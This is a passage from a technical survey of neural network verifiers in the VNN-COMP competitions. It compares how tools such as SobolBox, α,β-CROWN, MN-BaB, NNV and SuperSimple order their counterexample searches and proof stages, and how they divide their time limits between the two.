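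3. **Refine.** It selects promising areas around the points with the most extreme outputs and runs two optimisers there. *Particle swarm optimisation* moves a group of points through the region and pulls each towards the best place it has visited and the best place the group has found. *L-BFGS-B* follows the slope from a single point, estimates the curvature from its recent steps and respects the input limits.
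4. **Search nearby.** SobolBox tests the refined points for violations. It also runs Sign-OPT around them, an attack that needs only a yes or no for each input it tries.
5. **Decide.** It takes the range of outputs it has found and asks Z3 whether any outputs within that range would violate the property. If none would, SobolBox answers "unsat". If the check is inconclusive, it answers "unknown".

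BoxRL-NNV had no equivalent of step 4. It tested only its original samples, so it could refine one of them into a counterexample and still answer "unknown". Das reports that on 50 ACAS Xu problems it found 15 counterexamples, answered "holds" on 20 and answered "unknown" on 15, taking 319 seconds in total. The description of SobolBox in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, includes Sobol samples and L-BFGS-B but not the particle swarm or Sign-OPT.

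SobolBox assumes that violations are most likely near the highest or lowest outputs. This assumption holds when the property compares a single output with a fixed number. For example, if the output must stay below 5, a counterexample exists if and only if the maximum is at least 5, so it makes sense to search for the maximum.

The assumption is weaker when the property compares two outputs. Let the correct class have score A = 10x and its rival

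B = 10x − 1 + ReLU(1.2 − 12·|x − 0.53|),

with x between 0 and 1. Both scores are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, and A leads by 1 at both ends. B catches up only between about 0.513 and 0.547. An optimiser that looks for extreme values of A or B moves away from the counterexamples, so SobolBox would depend on its initial samples to find one. An attack on the margin A − B can follow its slope from anywhere within 0.1 of x = 0.53.

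### Why its "unsat" answers are unsound

Sampling can only underestimate the range of an output. Every value SobolBox finds is possible, but it may miss more extreme ones, so it can't prove that a violation is impossible. Bound propagation can prove this when its range contains no violation, because it overestimates the true range.

A steeper version of the toy network shows how this can fail. Let the margin be 0.5 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999), which falls to −0.5 at x = 1 and has counterexamples from 0.9995 upwards. The largest of the first 512 Sobol points is 511/512, or about 0.998, so the margin is exactly 0.5 at all of them and the sampled range is a single positive number. The slope is zero at each point, so L-BFGS-B makes no progress. Unless the swarm or Sign-OPT lands near x = 1, SobolBox will return "unsat" for an unsafe instance.

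In the 2026 competition, such answers were usually right. Ladner and colleagues count 204 correct "unsat" answers from SobolBox across all benchmarks, compared with the two wrong results on the image-generating networks. But an answer can count as correct without a proof, because the organisers overrule "unsat" only when another tool provides a valid counterexample. On the image-generating networks, SobolBox got credit for nine safe instances, although no other tool proved more than eight.

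### How many counterexamples SobolBox found

SobolBox entered eleven benchmarks in 2026. The table compares its counterexamples with those of α,β-CROWN. No other tool found more than α,β-CROWN on any of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Inputs | SobolBox | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tllverifybench | Synthetic piecewise linear functions | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 6 | 6 |
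| linearizenn | Steer a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| acasxu | Collision avoidance | 5 | 42 | 47 |
| cgan | Generate images | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| sat_relu | Encode logical formulas | 2–100 | 49 | 50 |
| safenlp | Classify sentences | 30 | 203 | 662 |
| ml4acopf | Plan power flows in a grid | 22–402 | 3 | 6 |
| collins_rul_cnn | Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 17 | 17 |
| dist_shift | Classify distorted digits | 792 | 8 | 8 |
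| metaroom | Recognise objects as a camera moves | 5,376 | 4 | 6 |

Each property in tllverifybench compares one output with a number, the case that suits SobolBox best. The benchmark's designer also chose that number using random outputs from each network, so that it had a roughly even chance of lying within the network's range.

SobolBox, which uses sampling and refinement, missed five counterexamples on ACAS Xu but still found more than SuperSimple and n2v, two tools that search with PGD and found 38 each. Sampling and refinement can therefore beat a basic gradient attack when the networks have only five inputs, as they do in ACAS Xu.

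The good results on networks with hundreds of inputs are less surprising given how few of those inputs can vary in some benchmarks. In collins_rul_cnn, the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 inputs vary. In dist_shift, the digit image is fixed. It has 784 pixels, so only 8 of the 792 inputs should be left to search. Metaroom is a harder test because every pixel has its own range, but SobolBox still found four of six counterexamples.

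### Dimension or time on safenlp?

SobolBox did much worse on safenlp, where it found 203 of 662 counterexamples (31%). All 30 of the benchmark's inputs can vary. It also allows 20 seconds per instance, while every other benchmark SobolBox entered allowed more than a minute on average.

SobolBox's running times on ACAS Xu suggest that the limit matters. On the first 45 instances, all of them safe, each run took between 64.9 and 69.1 seconds. When the initial samples contained a counterexample, SobolBox could finish in less than half a second. A full run on ACAS Xu thus takes more than three times as long as safenlp allows. If runs on safenlp are similar, the time limit cuts most of them off during refinement, and only the early stages can produce counterexamples. This would also explain why SobolBox gave no "unsat" answers on the 418 safe instances of safenlp, although it gave 115 on ACAS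 Xu. (There is another possible reason. The safenlp networks compare two scores, and if the sampled ranges of the scores overlap, SobolBox can't rule out a violation and answers "unknown".)

The number of inputs probably contributes too, because extra inputs weaken the initial sampling more than any other part of the search. However, NNV, a verifier that samples before it attempts a proof, found 645 of the 662 counterexamples. Some may have come from its later analysis, but if most came from its samples, 30 inputs are not too many for sampling on this benchmark, and the problem is more likely SobolBox's time limit or its choice of what to optimise. Running SobolBox on safenlp with a two-minute limit would help to separate these explanations.

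### Why corners work on sat_relu

The sat_relu benchmark tests whether verifiers give correct answers, so its designer built instances whose answers he knew in advance. Each instance encodes a logical formula with true-or-false variables, made up of clauses such as "a or not b or c" that must all hold. Half of the 100 formulas have a solution, which makes their instances unsafe.

A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Ladner and colleagues don't give the exact weights, but the following construction has the right number of neurons.

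- **Clauses.** The clause "a or not b or c" becomes ReLU(b − a − c). At the corners of the input box, this is 1 when the clause fails (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
- **Binary inputs.** Each input x contributes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to the second output. This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, for example 0.3 at x = 0.3 and 0.2 at x = 0.8.

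Every counterexample is therefore a corner of the box. Apart from rounding, a uniform sample has zero probability of landing on one, even if the formula has many solutions. Sampling only corners avoids this problem, and with 10 variables a program can test all 1,024 of them. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, too many to test. A random corner satisfies a three-variable clause with probability 7/8, so on average about one corner in 630,000 satisfies a random formula with 100 clauses, and the fraction shrinks as the number of clauses grows.

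SobolBox has a separate mode for such problems. It rounds its Sobol points to 0 or 1 and then runs a discrete optimiser, which changes some of the values and keeps the result if it is no worse. In the construction above, the first output at any corner equals 1 minus the number of failed clauses, so comparing outputs shows whether a change has helped. SobolBox found 49 of the 50 counterexamples. It never returns "unsat" in this mode, so it settled none of the safe instances.

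NNV found all 50 counterexamples, but it is unclear how. Ladner and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues both describe its first stage as a "simulation-guided search" with a fixed number of samples, but neither group says how NNV draws them. Uniform samples alone could not have produced these counterexamples. NNV may also sample corners, or its later analysis may have found the counterexamples. The later analysis seems the less likely source, because it did not prove any of the 50 safe instances safe.

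## Which tools attack first, and how are their stages ordered?

Among verifiers whose developers describe an order, most search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. α,β-CROWN does this by default, and so do MN-BaB, NNV and SuperSimple. α,β-CROWN can also be set to attack later, Agate runs the attack and the proof at the same time, and SuperSimple stops if a quick proof fails, because it has no complete verifier. Developers tend to describe their proof methods in detail and their attacks in a sentence or less, often omitting the number of steps or restarts.

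### The pgd_order option in α,β-CROWN

In MATLAB's interface to α,β-CROWN, each stage of the usual pipeline has its own setting. One turns the initial bounding pass on or off, and another can be set to either branch and bound or "skip". The third, `AttackPgdOrder`, determines when the attack runs and corresponds to `pgd_order` in α,β-CROWN's own configuration files. MathWorks lists five values for `AttackPgdOrder` but doesn't define them. The table gives the likely meaning of each, inferred from its name and the usual pipeline.

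| Value | Likely position of the attack |
|---|---|
| before (default) | Before the bounding pass |
| after | After the bounding pass |
| middle | Between two other steps, though the name doesn't show which |
| input_bab | During branch and bound on the input region |
| skip | No initial attack |

The toy networks f (unsafe) and g (safe) show the effect of this choice. "Before" is the order described earlier, in which the attack finds a counterexample for f and only g reaches the bounding pass. With "after", the bounding pass proves g safe immediately, so the attack never runs on it. For f, the pass returns an inconclusive lower limit of −0.5, so the attack runs next. With "skip", f goes straight from the bounding pass to branch and bound, which has to find the counterexample.

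In every case a failed attack simply hands the instance to the next stage.

### α,β-CROWN's settings for ACAS Xu

The developers of α,β-CROWN used a non-default order for ACAS Xu. A configuration file from their 2023 competition folder, reproduced in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, sets `pgd_order` to "after" and the number of restarts to 10,000. The file doesn't set the number of steps per restart, so if the default of 100 applies, a failed attack takes a million steps in total.

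The same file switches off the initial bounding pass and turns on splitting of the input region. Together with the descriptions in the MATLAB manual, its settings imply this schedule for the splitting:

1. **From the start.** α,β-CROWN splits the five-dimensional region and bounds up to 1,000 pieces at a time with CROWN, the backward linear method described earlier. It cuts each piece across its longest side.
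2. **After 20 seconds.** If the instance is still undecided, it switches to α-CROWN, which takes longer and gives tighter bounds. It also starts to cut along the input with the most influence on the bound, taking the width of the piece into account.
3. **After 80 seconds.** It starts PGD attacks during the splitting. With the 116-second limit that ACAS Xu had in 2026, this would leave 36 seconds for them.

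The position of the attack with "after" is less clear. The name suggests that it follows the bounding pass, but this configuration has no such pass. If α,β-CROWN skips the pass and then attacks, the attack still precedes all the splitting, so the order is effectively attack-first. If the attack comes after branch and bound instead, it can only run late or not at all. MathWorks doesn't explain which happens.

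The default delay appears to be 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, so in practice PGD never starts during input splitting. The developers therefore chose to add a late attack for ACAS Xu by setting the delay to 80 seconds. At least in its settings, α,β-CROWN has no single order of stages for every benchmark.

### MN-BaB attacks first and keeps testing inputs

MN-BaB is a complete verifier from ETH Zurich. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) report that they try to falsify every property with an adversarial attack before certification. Their description of the experimental set-up does not name the attack or give its steps and restarts.

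If the attack fails, MN-BaB computes a lower limit with DeepPoly, a method equivalent to CROWN, and then refines it with *multi-neuron constraints*. These are linear inequalities that limit the values several ReLUs can take together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and the margin is

2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

A method that bounds each ReLU separately allows the two terms to add up to 3, so its lower limit for the margin is −0.5. But their sum never actually exceeds 2. Adding this as a constraint raises the lower limit to 0.5, which proves the property. If the refined bounds are still inconclusive, MN-BaB starts branch and bound, splitting on ReLUs.

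MN-BaB also uses its bounds to find counterexamples. Every bounding step produces a linear function that lies below the margin and is lowest at a corner of the region. MN-BaB runs the network on that corner, and if the true margin there is negative, it has a counterexample and can stop. The test resembles a single signed-gradient step, except that the slope comes from a bound on the whole region rather than from the network's gradient at one point.

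This matters for the toy f when a PGD run gets stuck at x = 0.4. The input to f's only ReLU ranges from −0.9 to 0.1, and over that range the best linear upper bound on the ReLU is 0.1x. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − x. This lower bound is smallest at x = 1, where the true margin is −0.5. The first bounding step therefore finds a counterexample that the PGD run missed.

However, when MN-BaB splits on ReLUs, the input region stays the same, so this test only tries corners of the original box. Like corner sampling, it cannot find the interior counterexamples of the V-shaped margin 10·|x − 0.53| − 0.1. The initial attack has a better chance because it can stop anywhere inside the region.

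Ferrari and colleagues' results on small colour images give an idea of how common each outcome is. They ran MN-BaB on the first 100 test images for three residual networks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They report how many images MN-BaB proved safe and an empirical upper bound on how many could be safe. Subtracting this bound from the number of correctly classified images presumably gives the number with a known counterexample.

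| Network | Classified correctly | Counterexample known | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A | 84 | 9 | 55 | 20 |
| ResNet6-B | 79 | 8 | 67 | 4 |
| ResNet8-A | 83 | 13 | 23 | 47 |

The proved column shows results for MN-BaB's best configuration. Ferrari and colleagues do not report how many of the counterexamples the initial attack found. A failed attack can be followed by a long search that gives no answer. On ResNet8-A, MN-BaB took 371 seconds per image on average and left more than half of the correctly classified images undecided.

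MN-BaB came second in the 2022 competition. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), the team chose its proof method by hand for each benchmark. Besides splitting on ReLUs, the tool could split the input region or encode the whole problem as a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), in which a 0-or-1 variable represents the state of each undecided ReLU. With input splitting, the corners do change from piece to piece. The team's description of this entry doesn't mention an attack, although the research paper does.

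### OVAL-BaB treats the attack as part of branch and bound

OVAL-BaB, from the University of Oxford, does not sharply separate its attack and proof stages. The OVAL group's documentation presents verification as a search for the lowest margin in the region. A bounding method gives a lower limit on that minimum, and an attack gives an upper limit, because the margin at any permitted input is at least as high as the minimum. The property holds if the lower limit rises above zero, and the attack has found a counterexample if the upper limit is zero or less.

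For the toy f, a bounding pass gives a lower limit of −0.5. An attack that gets stuck at x = 0.4 gives an upper limit of 0.5, so the minimum is between these limits and the instance is undecided. An attack that reaches x = 1 lowers the upper limit to −0.5, which equals the lower limit, so the instance is decided.

The attack is a version of the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which the group adapted to properties other than misclassification. MI-FGSM works like PGD but remembers earlier gradients. Each step updates a running direction m and then moves the input:

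m ← μ·m + ∇L(x) / ‖∇L(x)‖₁

x ← clip( x − α · sign(m), l, u )

The number μ determines how much of the old direction remains. With one input and μ = 1, three positive gradients in a row bring m to 3. One negative gradient then lowers m only to 2, so the attack keeps moving in the same direction. This can carry it over a small bump in the margin where PGD would turn back.

The OVAL-BaB group's description of its 2021 entry, which Bak and colleagues include, lists three components: a splitting rule, a bounding method and a search for counterexamples. Neither this description nor the group's documentation explains whether the attack also runs once before the first bounds are computed. Users set OVAL-BaB's parameters in a configuration file, and the general documentation doesn't give the number of steps or restarts.

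ERAN, an older verifier from ETH Zurich, attacked first in only one of its two modes. Its developers wrote in 2021 that in incomplete mode it ran PGD and then tried increasingly precise bounding methods, which take more computation. They wrote that complete mode generated concrete counterexamples, but did not mention PGD there. One plausible reason is that an exact solver can return an input that breaks the property, whereas a bounding method that fails to prove a property usually can't show that it is false.

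### Sampling before reachability analysis in NNV

NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, uses samples instead of a gradient attack. Ladner and colleagues report that the NNV team adapts the settings to each benchmark but used the same general sequence for all of them in 2026.

1. **Search.** NNV tests a fixed number of samples, which the team doesn't specify, and stops if one of them is a counterexample.
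2. **Approximate analysis.** It computes a set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output. If that set includes no violation, the instance is safe. If it does include one, NNV tries a second, less conservative approximation.
3. **Exact analysis.** Where the network is small enough, NNV computes the exact set of outputs. It continues until it has verified the property or runs out of time.

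On some benchmarks, NNV begins the analysis with a more precise method, or even the exact one. It can also use conformal prediction, a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

NNV represents these sets as *star sets*, each made up of a centre point plus combinations of direction vectors whose coefficients obey linear constraints. In exact analysis, NNV splits a set in two at each ReLU that could be on or off. The toy f has one split, at x = 0.9. The margin is 0.5 on the left piece and falls from 0.5 to −0.5 on the right one. Intersecting the right piece with the violating region leaves the interval from 0.95 to 1, which contains every counterexample, whereas an attack would have returned only one.

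If sampling misses all the counterexamples, the approximate analysis usually can't find one, because a violation in its output set may not correspond to any real input. Finding one then depends on the exact analysis, which may not finish in time. In 2021, NNV's developers described the reachability analysis but did not mention an initial search.

Their newer tool, n2v, is a Python version of NNV. It first entered the competition in 2026 and uses PGD to look for counterexamples. Its developers built it on PyTorch, which computes gradients automatically and so makes PGD easy to add. They list PGD as a feature but don't give its settings or say when it runs. Since n2v succeeds NNV, it may well search for counterexamples first too.

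### Attack and proof in parallel

Agate, which Shriver entered in 2026, runs a simple adversarial attack alongside interval bound propagation with input splitting, so neither comes first. The run ends if the attack finds a counterexample or the bound propagation finds a proof.

Both work on the same transformed network. Agate builds the property into the network much as DNNF does, but combines all the ways to violate the property into a single model.

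On the toy f, the attack might find a counterexample immediately. If all its starting points lie below 0.9 and it gets stuck, the splitting still reaches an answer after five halvings. With g, the interval bounds prove the property on the first pass, so Agate doesn't have to wait for the attack to finish. The drawback is that the two methods share the hardware. In the competition, both used the graphics processor except on very small models. The only tuning Shriver did for particular benchmarks was to reduce the batch size on those with large models.

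Agate came last of the thirteen tools, but this is poor evidence against running the methods in parallel. Shriver describes Agate as an early implementation, and a late bug in its counterexample processing contributed to the result by producing invalid counterexamples. The competition also didn't include a fair test, which would run the same attack and the same proof method both in sequence and in parallel.

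### Attacking without a complete verifier

Kaulen's SuperSimple runs PGD first and, if it finds no counterexample, computes bounds with CROWN. If those bounds are too loose, it tries α-CROWN, and if α-CROWN is also inconclusive, it returns "unknown". It does not use branch and bound. Kaulen wrote it as a baseline, to find out how many instances simple techniques can settle and which benchmarks have become too easy. In 2026 it entered every benchmark on a machine without a graphics processor and came ninth. Kaulen does not give the number of PGD steps or restarts in his description.

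The two bounding methods differ in how they treat a ReLU whose input could have either sign. CROWN replaces it from below with a line through zero of fixed slope α, while α-CROWN adjusts α to get the best final bound. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and the margin is

ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1.

The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives the lower bound (α − 0.5)x + 0.1, whose minimum over the interval is 0.1 − |α − 0.5|. With α fixed at 0 or 1, this is −0.4, which is inconclusive. α-CROWN can move α to 0.5, which raises the bound to 0.1 and proves the property. Unlike branch and bound, it does this without creating subproblems.

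α,β-CROWN can run in the same way if the user switches off branch and bound. In one of its MATLAB examples, MathWorks does this for 20 images of handwritten digits, with 100 PGD restarts and CROWN bounds. The result is 13 violated, 4 verified and 3 unproven. Since there was no branch and bound, the attack presumably found the 13 violations. A complete verifier would go on to work on the last three.

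Some competition entries, such as DNNF in 2021, have left out the proof altogether. CGDTest, from the University of Waterloo and Borealis AI, entered in 2022 with only a gradient search. It turns the conditions for a counterexample into a loss that is zero when all of them hold, then descends from a random input until the loss reaches zero. Müller and colleagues list it in fifth place out of eleven, ahead of several complete verifiers. The rules that year gave two bonus points to the fastest tool on each instance and one to the second fastest, which favoured quick searches.

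### Marabou, PyRAT and NeuralSAT

The developers of three well-known verifiers do not mention an attack in their competition descriptions.

**Marabou** grew out of Reluplex. Its 2021 and 2022 descriptions both start with a query to solve and include no preliminary search. In 2021 it first used DeepPoly to tighten the bounds on the network's values, then divided the processor cores between two complete methods: an MILP solver and a procedure the team had not yet published. The 2022 version combined bound propagation with a specialised convex optimisation procedure and split hard problems into parts it could solve in parallel. Marabou did not enter in 2026.

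**PyRAT**, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third in 2026. It computes sets guaranteed to contain the network's outputs, using zonotopes, symmetric shapes that take little compute to pass through a network. It splits the input region for small networks and splits on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

**NeuralSAT**, from George Mason University, came fourth. It is structured like a solver for logical formulas. One part chooses states for the ReLUs, and another computes bounds to check whether a violation is still possible under those choices. If none is possible, NeuralSAT records which combination of states caused the conflict and avoids it. The team says the tool needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, so any attack it contains probably uses the same settings on all of them.

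These tools may still have an attack that their descriptions omit. The α,β-CROWN descriptions for 2021, 2022 and 2026 leave out its attack, even though PGD is the first stage of its usual pipeline, and the 2022 description of MN-BaB also leaves out its attack. Seven of the thirteen descriptions for 2026, including those of all top four tools, mention no attack or sampling. A team with limited space is more likely to write about a new proof method than about a standard attack. Only the code or a detailed log would show whether PyRAT, NeuralSAT or Marabou searches first.

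### Attack stages by tool

The years in the table refer to the version or description on which each row relies, since developers change their tools between competitions.

| Tool and year | Attack | Order | Published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, MATLAB defaults (2026) | PGD | Before the bounding pass | 100 steps, 64 restarts |
| α,β-CROWN, ACAS Xu configuration (2023) | PGD | "after", plus attacks after 80 seconds of input splitting | 10,000 restarts |
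| MN-BaB (2022) | Adversarial attack, type not given | Before certification, with further tests at corners of the region | None |
| OVAL-BaB (2021) | MI-FGSM | Part of branch and bound | None in the general documentation |
| ERAN, incomplete mode (2021) | PGD | Before bounding | None |
| NNV (2026) | Sampling | Before reachability analysis | Fixed number of samples, not given |
| n2v (2026) | PGD | Not given | None |
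| Agate (2026) | Simple adversarial attack | In parallel with interval bounds and input splitting | None |
| SuperSimple (2026) | PGD | Before CROWN and α-CROWN, with no complete stage | None |
| CGDTest (2022) | Gradient descent | No proof stage | None |
| Marabou (2021, 2022) | None described | Bounds, then complete solvers (2021) | – |
| PyRAT (2026) | None described | Not given | – |
| NeuralSAT (2026) | None described | Not given | – |

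## How should the time limit be divided between attacking and proving?

Whether to attack first depends on how often the attack succeeds and how long each stage takes.

### When attacking first saves time

Let q be the share of instances that the attack settles. On these, the proof stage would have taken P seconds on average and the attack takes only a seconds, which saves P − a. On all other instances the attack fails after c seconds, and the proof stage then runs as it would have anyway. The average saving per instance is

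q(P − a) − (1 − q)c,

so attacking first is faster if q(P − a) exceeds (1 − q)c.

Suppose the prover would take P = 60 seconds on an instance that the attack can settle, a successful attack takes a = 1 second, and a failed attack takes c = 6 seconds. If the attack settles a quarter of the instances, attacking first saves an average of 0.25 × 59 − 0.75 × 6 = 10.25 seconds per instance compared with proving first. If it settles only 2%, attacking first adds an average of 4.7 seconds. The two orders take the same time when the attack settles a fraction c/(P − a + c) of the instances, which is about 9% here.

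Halving the failure time c lowers the break-even share to about 5%, while halving the success time a barely changes it. If the proof stage would run out of time on an unsafe instance, P is the time limit, and a successful attack also changes the result from "unknown" to "unsafe".

The right choice can differ between networks of the same general kind. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran verifiers on image classifiers and let every pixel change by up to 0.012. On ReLU networks for handwritten digits, three GPU verifiers together found 128 of 2,500 instances unsafe. On ReLU networks for small colour photographs, they found 2,262 of 2,500 unsafe. With the times above, an attack that found all of these counterexamples would lose 2.7 seconds per instance on the digits and save 53 on the photographs. (Verifiers sometimes disagree, and some return no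 counterexample that could settle the matter. König counted such instances as safe, so the unsafe shares may be slightly too low.)

### Attack or bounding pass first?

Even a verifier that always attacks before branch and bound can make its single bounding pass before or after the attack. Suppose the attack always takes A seconds and settles a share q of the instances, while the bounding pass always takes B seconds and settles a share s. The attack settles only unsafe instances and the pass only safe ones, so the two shares never overlap. The average times are

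attack first: A + (1 − q)B

bounding first: B + (1 − s)A.

The first is smaller if qB > sA, or equivalently q/A > s/B, so the stage that settles more instances per second should go first. Branch and bound doesn't affect the comparison, because the same instances reach it in either order.

Most attacks stop when they succeed, so A isn't fixed. When the attack settles an instance, it takes a seconds in either order, so a doesn't affect the comparison. Bounding first wastes B seconds on each instance that the attack settles, while attacking first wastes c seconds on each instance that the bounding pass settles. The correct value for A is therefore c, the time the attack takes when it fails.

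For example, suppose the attack settles 25% of the instances and takes 6 seconds to fail, while the bounding pass settles 40% and takes 1 second. Bounding first wastes an average of 0.25 seconds per instance, compared with 2.4 seconds for attacking first, so bounding should go first.

### What the 2026 run times include

Ladner and colleagues list how long each tool took on each instance, but not how long each stage took, so all stage times below are inferences.

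The listed times depend on how the organisers treated start-up overhead, such as loading libraries and reserving a GPU. They measured this overhead as each tool's shortest run time on a set of trivial networks, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. The organisers write in one part of the rules that they subtract the overhead from the run time, and in another that they used it only to adapt the timeouts. The listed times must exclude it, because α,β-CROWN has an overhead of 5.6 seconds but many listed times of about 0.3 seconds.

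The subtraction isn't exact. If the shortest trivial run included a brief attack, the organisers subtracted that too. Bak and colleagues also found in 2021 that some tools had different overheads in CPU and GPU mode, so subtracting a single figure penalised the runs that used the GPU. Differences between two times for the same tool are therefore more reliable than either time alone.

| Tool and benchmark | Unsafe instances it settled | Safe instances it settled |
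|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple, ACAS Xu | 0.2 to 6.1 s | About 6.5 or 9.6 s |
| α,β-CROWN, ACAS Xu | About 0.3 s | About 0.27 s, or mostly 1.4 to 2.5 s |
| NeuralSAT, ACAS Xu | Mostly under 0.5 s, two at about 17 s | Mostly 11 to 13 s |
| SuperSimple, cora | About 0.2 s | Mostly 18 to 20 s |

### SuperSimple's stages on ACAS Xu

SuperSimple is the easiest tool to analyse because Kaulen published the order of its stages: PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. Of its 54 proofs on ACAS Xu, 14 took about 6.5 seconds and 40 took about 9.6 seconds, presumably because CROWN was enough for the first group and the second also needed α-CROWN.

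PGD is SuperSimple's only way to find a counterexample, and the slowest of the 38 counterexamples it found took 6.1 seconds, so the full attack must last between about 6.1 and 6.5 seconds. That gives c ≈ 6.3, at most 0.4 seconds for CROWN, and about 3.1 seconds for α-CROWN.

The successful attacks averaged 1.9 seconds, and q was 38/186, or 20%. By the first rule, a complete verifier with this attack would save time on ACAS Xu only if its proof stage needed more than about 26 seconds on average to settle each of the same 38 unsafe instances.

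By the second rule, SuperSimple runs its stages in the wrong order for this benchmark. PGD settles about 3% of the instances per second of failed attack (0.20/6.3), while CROWN settles at least 19% per second and α-CROWN about 7%. Running CROWN and α-CROWN before PGD would save 54 × 6.3 = 340 seconds on the safe instances and add 38 × 3.5 = 133 seconds on the unsafe ones, for a net saving of 207 seconds, or 1.1 seconds per instance. The new order would not have changed SuperSimple's score, because all these answers came long before the 116-second limit.

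### Was "after" right for α,β-CROWN?

The 2023 ACAS Xu configuration that MathWorks reproduces sets the attack to "after" and skips the initial bounding pass. But input splitting has to bound the whole region before dividing it, so its first step can serve as that pass.

α,β-CROWN's 2026 times fit this reading, although its settings may have changed since 2023. Wherever SuperSimple needed only CROWN and both tools have a legible time, α,β-CROWN took about 0.27 seconds. Its other safe instances took at least 1.4 seconds. One explanation is that α,β-CROWN first bounds the region once, then runs an attack that takes about 1.1 seconds to fail, and then splits. The gap could also come from setting up the splitting. If the attack came first instead, a failed attack would have to fit into those 0.27 seconds.

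Under the first explanation, the rule narrowly supports attacking after the first bounds. An attack that settled all 47 unsafe instances would settle 47/14 ≈ 3.4 times as many instances as the first bounds, so it should go first only if it takes less than 3.4 times as long. With c = 1.1 and B at most 0.27, it takes at least four times as long. The order makes little difference, since attacking first would waste about 15 seconds over the whole benchmark and bounding first would waste at most 13.

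α,β-CROWN found the counterexamples in about half a second or less. The attacks that the 2023 file schedules after 80 seconds of splitting would therefore have had nothing left to find.

α,β-CROWN compares less well on a benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers that Kaulen proposed. It took 17, 39 and 56 seconds on three unsafe instances that SuperSimple settled in under 3 seconds without a GPU. α,β-CROWN may have computed bounds first or run a more elaborate attack. One reason Kaulen gave for entering SuperSimple was to expose cases like this, where a simple method is faster because a stronger tool has unnecessary overhead or poor settings.

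### NeuralSAT's eleven seconds

The NeuralSAT team doesn't mention an attack, but the run times suggest that the tool runs one. It settled most unsafe ACAS Xu instances in under half a second, while its proofs almost never took less than 11 seconds, even on instances that α,β-CROWN proved in 0.27 seconds. An attack with a fixed budget before the proof would produce this pattern, but so would a proof engine that takes a long time to start.

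If all 11 seconds are a failed attack, attacking first would save time only if the proof stage needed more than about 39 seconds on the instances that the attack settles, which are about 22% of the benchmark. Two unsafe instances suggest that it needs less. NeuralSAT settled them after about 17 seconds, or 6 seconds after the supposed attack ended. With P = 6, attacking first would lose about 7 seconds per instance. But two instances are a small sample, and they may not resemble the ones that the attack settles. NeuralSAT still proved all 139 safe instances within the limit, so it lost no points there because of the delay.

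### How scoring changes the best split

In both 2021 and 2022, the fastest tool on an instance earned 2 bonus points and the second fastest earned 1. In 2021, being fastest raised the reward from 1 point to 3 on an unsafe instance that the organisers' simple attack could break, but only from 10 to 12 on a safe instance.

Bak and colleagues counted any time under 1 second as exactly 1 second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. A short attack therefore often did not lower a tool's score. For instance, a failed attack of 0.5 seconds followed by a proof of 0.4 seconds scored the same as the proof alone. A tool whose attack took six seconds to fail could lose the speed bonus on every safe instance that a rival proved quickly. The 2025 and 2026 rules had no speed bonus.

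Without a bonus, a tool loses points for a failed attack only if the attack pushes a proof past the time limit. On ACAS Xu, a 6.3-second attack would affect only the very few proofs that take between 109.7 and 116 seconds. The tool n2v took 110 seconds on one safe instance, so it would have lost 10 points if it had taken another 6.3 seconds. α,β-CROWN took about 13 seconds on one of the hardest instances and had more than 100 seconds left.

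Short limits leave much less time for branch and bound. The designers of the cora benchmark set a short limit, 30 seconds on average, to encourage fast verification. Its networks are image classifiers with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs each. SuperSimple needed 18 to 20 seconds for most of its proofs there, so a complete verifier that ran the same stages first, on the same hardware, would have only 10 to 12 seconds left for branch and bound.

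To maximise the number of solved instances, a verifier should keep attacking until one more second of attack gains fewer instances than it costs the proof stage. Suppose that 5% of the instances are unsafe ones that only the attack can settle, and that t seconds of attack settle a share

G(t) = 0.05(1 − e^(−0.1t)).

Suppose also that each tenfold increase in proof time settles another 10% of the instances. With x seconds left for the proof, losing one more second then reduces the share of instances settled by about 0.10/(2.3x). Setting this equal to the slope of G gives a best attack length of about 24 seconds for a 116-second limit and about 5 seconds for a 20-second limit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the best attack can be much longer when only solved instances count than when the aim is to save time.

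When SuperSimple answers "unknown", it has used only about 10 of its 116 seconds. It found 16 of its 38 ACAS Xu counterexamples in the first second and 31 within three seconds, but three came after the fifth second, so the attack was still succeeding shortly before it ended. SuperSimple has no complete verifier to run afterwards, so it could spend the remaining time on more restarts without losing a point.

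### Steps or seconds?

A developer can limit an attack by steps or by time. With a step limit, the attack does the same work on every machine, which makes results easier to reproduce, but c then depends on the network and the hardware. SuperSimple's fastest proofs took 6.5 seconds on the small ACAS Xu networks and about 18 seconds on cora. A fixed number of PGD steps would explain part of this difference, although bounding a larger network also takes longer.

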